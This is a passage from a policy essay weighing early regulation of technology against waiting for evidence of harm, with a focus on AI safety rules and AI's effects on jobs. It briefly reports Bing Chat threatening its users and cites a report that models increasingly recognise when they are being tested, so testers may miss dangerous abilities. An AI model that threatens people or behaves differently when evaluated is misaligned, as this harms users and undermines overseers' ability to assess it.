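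Critics objected because the organisers had invited some lawyers and journalists but hardly anyone to speak for the public, and had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied them. The panel heard experts on both sides for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

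The Cambridge panel is a small example, but it suggests that lay people can judge a technical risk sensibly when someone explains it to them. It is harder to say whether a broader meeting at Asilomar would have produced better rules. It might have taken longer, and Berg and his colleagues wanted an agreement before researchers lost patience with the pause.

### Nuclear power

People who favour waiting often say that fear of nuclear power kept the world from having cleaner electricity for a generation. Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) gives one of the largest estimates of that loss. Lang calculated that if reactors had continued to spread and get cheaper as quickly as they did before about 1970, then by 2015 nuclear power would have cost about a tenth of what it did and would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing coal and gas.

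Coal smoke kills a great many people, but the calculation depends on extending an early trend for more than forty years. Nuclear construction costs also rose in France, which strongly supported the technology and came to get about 70% of its electricity from it.

Some scholars doubt that fear was the main cause. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that American reactor orders collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Public opposition was part of the reason, but inflation had also made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted.

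The effects of cost and fear on reactor construction are hard to separate, because stricter safety rules and legal challenges made reactors more expensive. France shows that a government could build far more of them than the United States did. Fear probably caused deaths by keeping coal plants open, but nobody can say with much confidence whether there were thousands or millions.

### Genetically modified crops

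The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004. Critics of precaution argue that such delays also cause harm, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* makes this point about regulation in general. The critics have a good case on food safety, because a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than other food.

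The best-known estimate of the harm from the delay concerns Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can blind or kill children. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade by not growing it. They calculated that, even counting the value of being able to decide later, the delay made sense only if the government thought growing the rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year.

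This estimate assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed that in *Disembedding grain* (2016), arguing that activists were not the main obstacle and that breeders were still struggling to produce a variety with good yields. Some of the delay attributed to opponents therefore probably came from years when the rice was not ready. Opponents have certainly delayed it since. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

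Both technologies also show what can happen when companies involve the public only late. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, wrote that the promoters of GM crops had ignored social concerns and so made the people they needed to persuade "profoundly suspicious and hostile". If Brown and Duguid are right, involving outsiders earlier might have led to less restriction.

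### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024, and many people expected realistic AI fakes to disrupt them. In January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, the US telecommunications regulator declared AI voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal. About twenty technology companies also promised to work against deceptive election content.

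The predicted upheaval from election deepfakes did not come. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that half of the AI creations they examined were not meant to deceive. The other half were deceptive, but their makers could have achieved much the same effect cheaply without AI.

The preparations may have helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But other image generators had fewer limits, and people who wanted to mislead voters kept using old photographs with false captions, so it is more likely that the fears were exaggerated.

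The mistake did little harm where the response was narrow. The rule on phone calls, for example, also protects people from ordinary fraud. California went further and restricted deceptive election fakes in general. A federal judge blocked most of that law in October 2024 because it probably violated freedom of speech.

### How often are alarms false?

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to identify false alarms systematically. They collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a danger that was not real. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the suspected danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

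| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

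Most of the cases came from four works by critics of regulation, who thought that governments or the public overreacted. The result is fairly embarrassing for these critics, who had included the destruction of the ozone layer, a real danger, in their list of imaginary ones.

But the sample shows only how often the regulators' accusers were wrong, by the reviewers' standards. Measuring how often the regulators themselves were wrong would require a sample of everything they had acted against, including cases that nobody complained about.

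The reviewers' standards are also disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they labelled many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm, sometimes because they treated a statistical association as a proven cause. An article from Cambridge Network criticises their definition for counting a scare as false only if a government regulates. This matters because a scare can change people's behaviour without regulation. During the MMR scare, many British parents stopped vaccinating their children although the authorities told them to continue. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had regulated in each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the sample.

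Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their review doesn't support that comparison, because it had no matching sample of ignored warnings. For ignored warnings, they relied on case studies such as those in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose editors wanted examples of regulators acting too late. The agency acknowledged that most of the authors had taken part in the events they described and held strong views about them. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs. The editors did invite industry representatives to suggest false alarms, but received no suitable examples.

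### The swine flu that did not return

Two of the four genuine false alarms led to unnecessary preparation rather than restrictions. One was in 1971, when the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. The other led to the 1976 vaccination campaign.

That January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Every earlier new strain that scientists knew of had led to a major epidemic. The government's advisers also remembered 1957, when most of the vaccine arrived too late. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

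One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some officials discussed this during a break but rejected it, because people would fall ill and die while the vaccine was being distributed. Their concern was reasonable, but acting on it meant vaccinating people before anyone knew whether the flu would return.

The swine flu that the US government prepared for in 1976 did not return. Around 40 million people had received the vaccine before reports linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, and the government suspended the vaccination campaign. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

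Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists believed in early 1976. They also credit the campaign with leaving behind a national system for monitoring disease. Still, the government could have started with the reversible step of making and storing the vaccine. That would have wasted money if the flu didn't spread, but it would not have made anyone ill.

### When a warning removes its own evidence

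Even a complete list of past warnings would be hard to interpret, because a warning can look foolish after people heed it and prevent the harm. Brown and Duguid call such predictions "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and mention the Y2K problem, in which older software stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

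The repairs may not explain why there were so few serious failures. Countries such as Italy and Russia repaired much less and also had few, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on computers than the United States did, and used some software that American companies had already fixed.

Brown and Duguid's other examples are less convincing. They write that Thomas Malthus, who predicted in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, helped prevent that future by warning of it. But they don't show that anyone invented a fertiliser or a better plough because of Malthus. Unless there is evidence that people heard the warning and reduced the harm by acting on it, the forecaster may simply have been wrong. There is such evidence in the ozone case, because chemists understand the reactions well enough to calculate what continued production would have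 done.

Lists of technologies that proved safe have a different problem, which is that they leave out the technologies that proved dangerous. In a 2023 public debate on AI, Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had thought passengers couldn't breathe on a fast train. These fears seem silly because all of these technologies are still in use. Nobody lists passenger airships with them, because people gave up airships after several disasters. Such lists show that some warnings were wrong, but we can't use them to work out what share were.

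The same selection effect weakens Tyler Cowen's argument from printing and fire. A perfect record so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though it isn't evidence of danger either. Lists like the European Environment Agency's have the opposite bias, because editors looking for ignored warnings will leave out the ones that governments were right to ignore.

### Did early warnings make algorithms fairer?

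Seth Lazar claims that early research reduced discrimination by algorithms. The easiest way to test this is to compare makers who were warned with makers who were not. Facial analysis software comes close to allowing that comparison.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named.

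| Company | Named in the first test? | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Same group, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first test improved a great deal, and on the second test all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. This is good but not conclusive evidence that public criticism changed the products, since Amazon and Kairos may have had worse software for other reasons. A more accurate product can also do a different kind of harm, for example if police use it to track people.

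Elsewhere the warnings came too late or had little effect. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, showed that software widely used by American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were. It predicted what patients would cost, and hospitals had been spending less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of the total. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against them. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

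Lazar's claim is therefore plausible for products that outsiders could buy and test, and whose makers cared about their reputations. It is doubtful for systems inside hospitals and government offices, where researchers needed private records to discover the bias. Nobody has measured the total harm, so we can't tell whether the research reduced it. The best-documented successes came from testing products already on sale, so they are better evidence for testing early and often than for predicting what a technology will do before it exists.

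## Should AI policy wait until harm shows in the data?

Researchers could measure the errors of facial analysis software because the products were already on sale. Many of AI's possible harms can't be measured yet, but governments still have to decide what to do about them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this the evidence dilemma. Measures adopted early on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it.

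The report itself was soon out of date. Its 96 experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before they published it in January, OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, which did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained abilities since the experts finished writing.

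In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the danger of acting early a little differently, warning that it can entrench measures that don't work. This is more serious than waste, because a government can drop a useless rule after a year but may be stuck with an entrenched one for decades. They also think good evidence is getting harder to collect. Models now more often recognise when somebody is testing them, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

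The evidence dilemma is broader than the Collingridge dilemma, which is about how hard a technology is to change. A government deciding whether to pay for retraining doesn't need to change AI, but it still has to decide how much evidence of job losses to require before acting.

### Who produces the evidence?

People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" generally want governments to delay costly rules until there is good evidence of harm. Gavin Newsom appealed to "empirical evidence and science" in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. That year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

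In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that setting a high bar for evidence before regulating favours delay, because the companies facing regulation help decide what evidence exists.

AI companies influence the evidence about harm partly by choosing what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also pay for or carry out much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

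A legislature that waits for documentary proof may not get it, because lawyers have told people not to write some of the evidence down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help somebody sue them.

Even honest researchers find some effects easier to study than others. They can easily tell when a language model insults an ethnic group, but they have to work harder to detect that it describes members of that group in subtly different terms. A policy based only on existing evidence will tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure.

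### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. They invite readers to guess the sources of three unlabelled quotations: a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

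The quotations sound alike, but people have also asked for more evidence of dangers that turned out not to exist, such as saccharin causing cancer. By 1965, independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer and the US Surgeon General had endorsed the finding, whereas nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that an AI model would cause a catastrophe.

The comparison works better as a warning about who does the research. Leaded petrol is an even closer match, since the government left the monitoring to the company that sold the additive. Casper and colleagues complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong.

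### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, often by requiring records and reports. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

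They list 15 goals for such rules, which amount to the following:

- Governments set up institutes to study AI's risks and test systems.
- Developers register their most advanced systems and document their intended uses, computing power, security and shutdown procedures.
- Developers assess the risks, plan how to reduce them, submit to an independent assessment and report on what happens after release.
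- Developers report serious incidents and label AI-generated content, and the law protects employees who report violations.
- Regulators see all of these documents, the public sees redacted versions, and courts can compare one developer's records with another's.

A February 2025 review found that the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15 measures. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

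Some critics object that reporting requirements would burden AI developers with paperwork. Supporters reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. Other critics fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Supporters answer that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

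The second reply is convincing. The first is less so, because a start-up can't spread the cost of an independent assessment over as many customers as Google can. Casper and colleagues partly address this by defending thresholds that limit the rules to systems that cost a lot to develop or use a lot of computing power. A process rule can also become a substantive one. If a company needs an assessor's approval before releasing a model, the assessor can block the release.

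### What California's advisers recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern advanced AI. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders, had both signed the article that Casper and colleagues criticised. Yet the advisers recommended many of the same things:

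- Developers should disclose more about their data, security, testing and effects on users.
- Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of being sued.
- The law should protect whistleblowers.
- The state should collect reports of harm after release, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects.

They also argued that policy makers can use evidence from simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Their best example is climate change. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming fairly accurately decades ago, while the company publicly emphasised how uncertain such projections were. Independent reviewers with access to the company's work could have told the public about the projected warming much sooner.

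Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. They want policy makers to consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This makes restrictions harder to justify but doesn't rule out reporting requirements.

California adopted some of these ideas in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Support for such rules has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report by AI researchers, recommends that policy makers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers.

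These measures would reveal much less about employment. An AI company can report that somebody used its model to attack a bank, but it can't see that an accounting firm decided not to hire a graduate. Bommasani and colleagues left the effects on work out of their study.

### What did the economists sign?

Governments have counted jobs for generations, so employment ought to be one of the easier effects of AI to observe. It is also the main subject of *We Must Act Now*, the statement of July 2026, which makes three points:

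1. AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
2. The economy could change more than it did in the Industrial Revolution, and much faster. The risks include "large-scale job displacement", and the opportunities include "major gains in living standards".
3. Economists, policy makers and technology leaders "must act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". They must also build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people and benefiting society.

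Korinek organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR. The first signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and within days the total was approaching 2,000, Axios reported. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. In 2023, Cowen had urged people to "take the plunge" with AI.

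Some signatories work for companies that build AI. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) names OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Members of Anthropic's economic research team, which Korinek had joined in March, also signed.

The signatories gave different reasons. Korinek said societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Cunningham compared the situation to "driving in the fog" and wanted a joint effort to understand it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Bengio told reporters that people should make democratic choices about AI instead of leaving the outcome to the market (ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026)). Daron Acemoglu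 wanted companies to change what they build, because he thinks pursuing artificial general intelligence amounts to planning to replace workers.

Acemoglu's aim goes well beyond Cunningham's. Someone could support better research without wanting the government to influence which products companies develop, but both requests appear in the same sentence of the statement.

Economists also disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three expected a gain.

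### The case against acting now

Cochrane mainly objects that the signatories skipped the usual steps for justifying regulation. On the Cato Institute podcast, he said that economists presume markets work, so anyone who wants to regulate should identify a market failure, show that a rule could fix it and consider how the government might fail too. He thinks the signatories showed only that AI "could do something".

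He also thinks that fears of lasting unemployment rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed. When mechanical looms spread in Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers lost wages. But cloth became much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that employment in textiles grew. If AI does cause problems, he would deal with them as they appear, as people did with air safety.

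Cochrane's test suits rules about what companies may build, but it leads to a different conclusion about research, because collecting public statistics involves a well-known market failure. A good survey of who is losing work helps everyone who reads it, so no single user has enough reason to pay for it. Economists are already writing plenty of papers about AI, as Cochrane complains, but many of these economists lack the data they need. Bengio and colleagues report that figures on AI use in particular occupations are scarce, especially outside the United States, so most researchers rely on estimates of which jobs AI could affect.

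Employment in textiles rose with the looms, but the wages of the skilled weavers did not recover. So even a government that expects AI to create plenty of jobs might plan help for the people who lose theirs.

Cochrane is suspicious of the company signatories because talk of powerful AI attracts investors, and regulation can keep new competitors away from companies that have already spent billions. He adds that people skilled at training neural networks have no special knowledge of the labour market. These are fair reasons to discount the companies' endorsement, though warning of mass job losses also carries a risk for them. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a Substack essay, mentions that a member of Congress has already proposed taxing AI companies on the text their models process.

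That essay mainly objects that politicians will ignore the careful wording and hear only "do something". Its example is the EU's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to help consumers but also increased market concentration. The law covered technologies that were much better understood than AI is now.

Arnold Kling, another economist, doubted that the effort would end well. In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026* (Kling, 2026), he suggested that readers lower their respect slightly for everyone who signed. He thought Cowen was only expressing a mood and was puzzled by Acemoglu, who has argued that AI's economic effects will be small. One of Kling's readers argued more fully against early regulation, saying that nobody understands the technology, governments are incompetent, big companies would capture the regulators, and other countries would keep developing AI. All four are arguments against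 restriction, though the first also gives a government some reason to study AI.

### Do nothing, or build the ability to respond?

Basharzad (2026) takes the firmest position in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation. He argues that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He complains that predictions of job losses depend on the word "could". For example, four in ten employers in one survey thought entry-level roles might disappear within five years, which is a forecast rather than a count of lost jobs.

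Basharzad blames government policy for youth unemployment in Britain, where more than a million people aged 16 to 24 are not in work, education or training. Employers there now pay higher payroll taxes and minimum wages. He also cites an economist who found that entry-level jobs were growing fastest at firms adopting AI aggressively.

Taxes and wages probably matter, but they can't easily explain one British finding that Bengio and colleagues cite. After ChatGPT's release, hiring slowed more at firms whose work was more exposed to AI, especially for junior positions. Payroll taxes rose for exposed and unexposed firms alike. The firms that adopt AI fastest may be growing for other reasons and have money for both software and staff.

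Basharzad asks for evidence of harm but not for evidence that waiting is safe. He is confident that markets will adapt, which is also a forecast. History supports that forecast, but nobody can yet confirm it for AI from the statistics.

Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on technology and jobs for 15 years, edited the statement instead of signing it. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (McAfee, 2026), he agrees with the call to understand AI but objects to steering it, which he calls "upstream governance", meaning rules for problems that may never arise. In his version, AI will bring major gains in living standards along with new risks and disruptions, so economists, policy makers and technology leaders must act now to understand it and build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

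McAfee's small edit makes the disagreement much clearer. He rejects restriction but keeps anticipation and preparation, so he is closer to many of the signatories than to Basharzad. One of his readers doubted that the US government could respond quickly to anything, since Congress has failed for over a decade to deal with the harm social media does to children. If that reader is right, a government that wants McAfee's quick response may have to pass some laws in advance, such as rules that release money for retraining when employment falls.

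### What do the labour figures show?

The best-known evidence of harm also comes from Brynjolfsson. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which he wrote with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a newer estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who both work at the investment firm Apollo, looked for effects on wages.

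| Measure | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations | 13% relative fall since late 2022 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| US white-collar jobs | 1.5 million fewer than the pre-pandemic trend predicts | Irwin and Brown |
| Total employment in the US and Denmark | No clear link with AI | Bengio and colleagues |
| US wages in occupations that use AI most | 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 | Edlich and Slok |
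| US unemployment | 4.1% in July 2026 | Cochrane, Cato Institute |
| US productivity | No visible effect yet | Cochrane, Cato Institute |

### Young workers

An occupation is "exposed" to AI if AI could do or help with many of its tasks, as in programming or customer service. The 13% measures how much worse young workers in the most exposed occupations did than those in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes that affected whole firms, so the result isn't simply due to struggling companies employing more young programmers.

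Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. One would expect this if AI can do the simple tasks that firms give to beginners but can't replace experience. Roughly the same thing also happens in an ordinary slowdown, when employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers in particular.

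Cochrane dismisses the evidence about young workers as anecdotal and suggests that many graduates chose the wrong degree. But the evidence comes from payroll records, which are much better than anecdotes, and degrees in communications don't explain a fall in employment among young software developers. His point that graduate hiring goes up and down anyway is stronger.

### The missing white-collar jobs

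The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between the number of white-collar jobs and an estimate of how many there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that white-collar work would have added since then under the estimate. If the old trend was unsustainable, part of the gap isn't a loss.

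The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the decline, because ChatGPT was less than five months old in April 2023 and few firms had reorganised around it. AI could still have prolonged it. The analysts call AI only a possible cause.

RAISE US has an interest in the subject. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers adapt, and that its partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. One of its founders, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, signed *We Must Act Now*. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but other researchers should check how much the estimate changes if they assume a different trend.

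The estimate's most useful finding is that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Most discussions of AI and jobs focus on mass layoffs, which are easier to notice because firms don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

### Wages

Edlich and Slok used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude, which is better than guessing which jobs AI might affect. They compared 321 occupations before and after 2023 and found no effect on employment. But real wage growth weakened in the occupations that used Claude most, especially among the lowest paid. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

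The pattern among low earners calls for caution because their wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and that growth was likely to slow with or without AI. Claude's users may also differ from people who use other companies' models. Still, the result illustrates how a government that tracks only the number of jobs could miss harm to pay.

### Unemployment and productivity

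Cochrane is right that 4.1% unemployment is low, which is good evidence against mass unemployment so far, but the overall rate is a poor measure of what happens to smaller groups. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so 1.5 million is less than one per cent of it. Graduates who can't find an office job may also take a job in a shop or go back to university, and then they don't count as unemployed.

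National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but gains for some workers can offset losses for others. Bengio and colleagues describe studies of online freelancers in which demand for writing and translation fell after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

Cochrane's remark that AI is everywhere except in the productivity statistics echoes what the economist Robert Solow said about computers in 1987. American productivity growth didn't speed up until the mid-1990s. People in 1987 could have rightly concluded from the missing effect that they had time to adapt, but not that computers didn't matter.

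We should not expect AI to have a large effect on economic output yet. In most workplace experiments, AI makes people 15 to 30% more productive at particular tasks. But Americans used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours, according to Narayanan's 2025 figures. A 30% gain in 3.5% of hours adds only about 1% to output, which economists could easily miss over a few years of ordinary ups and downs.

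Some of AI's benefits may also be hard to see. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) explains that jobs created by new technologies are hard to capture in standard statistics. A new kind of job may have no category of its own until statisticians revise their list.

### How long would waiting take?

These figures are compatible. If firms are recruiting fewer beginners but dismissing few people, young workers in exposed jobs will do badly while total employment and the unemployment rate barely change. AI may be part of the reason, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably are too. The evidence isn't good enough to show how much each contributed.

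Harm can take years to show in the data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their payroll study in August 2025, almost three years later, and four years after the release economists still disagree about whether AI is responsible. A government following Basharzad's rule would start designing its response only after economists had settled the argument.

This delay does less damage if the effects are also slow. A country that loses a few hundred thousand office jobs a year has some time to find out why, and an expensive programme started in 2023 might have helped the wrong people. But if Korinek is right that AI will compress decades of change into a few years, much of that change could happen while economists are still collecting data and arguing about causes. Nobody can tell from the present figures how fast the technology will move.

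People can shorten the lag without settling that question. A statistics office could ask employers every month how many beginners they hired and whether AI affected the decision. The survey would cost little and restrict nobody, and both Cochrane and Korinek would learn something from the answers.

### What have governments done?

In May 2026 Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26 on AI and work, which is almost entirely about study and preparation. International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento* lists what it tells state agencies to do:

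- review the research and build an employment dashboard
- study new safety-net programmes and review the rules for collective bargaining
- propose changes to the law on notice of mass layoffs
- study ways to direct some of AI companies' revenue towards uses the state selects

The centre is sceptical of regulation and thinks the order goes well beyond what the evidence supports. That criticism is reasonable for the last item, which could end in something like a tax on AI companies, but weaker for the dashboard, which is meant to supply evidence. The order is also consistent with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, when he refused to impose safety duties on developers without better evidence, because it directs his agencies to collect such evidence.

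The order may have a different weakness if AI mainly reduces hiring. The layoff law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice before dismissing many workers at once. A state that relied on these notices for its warning would receive few of them and miss the slowdown in hiring.

Congress has focused more on dangerous models than on jobs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

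| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties |

All three proposals combine collecting evidence with the power to restrict. Casper and colleagues' reasoning implies that Congress could adopt the testing now and debate the power to block models separately. Schiff's approval requirement needs the strongest justification, because it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would give the government knowledge that METR now gets only with the companies' permission.

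Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time. The act's evaluators would then face much more powerful systems than the ones Congress had in mind when it passed the act.

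## What can outsiders do without a reliable forecast?

Outsiders can take some useful steps before anyone knows how fast AI will change or whom it will affect, though each step still requires some guesswork. The options below are listed roughly in order of how much foresight they need, from least to most.

| Option | What people need to get right in advance |
|---|---|
| Tracking harms | Which events to record |
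| Reacting quickly | Which powers and skills a response will take |
| If-then commitments | Which sign to watch for, and what to do when it appears |
| Societal adaptation | How somebody could do harm with a given ability |
| Low-regret policies | How a policy would work in several different futures |

### Tracking harms

In November 2026, as Washington debated whether to slow AI down, Esmer and Ozel called for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms (*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*). With standard definitions, people could add up reports from a bank, a hospital and a school. Independent checks would help avoid a repeat of leaded petrol, where the seller did its own monitoring.

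*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a system for reporting AI incidents. The law would require some organisations to report, others could do so voluntarily, and members of the public would have an easy way to report too. Everyone would use the same system to classify incidents.

Testing before release can't replace incident reporting, because people use a general-purpose model in far more settings than testers can try. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that some abilities may emerge only after release. It also cites a theory that in systems this complex, severe accidents are inevitable given enough time.

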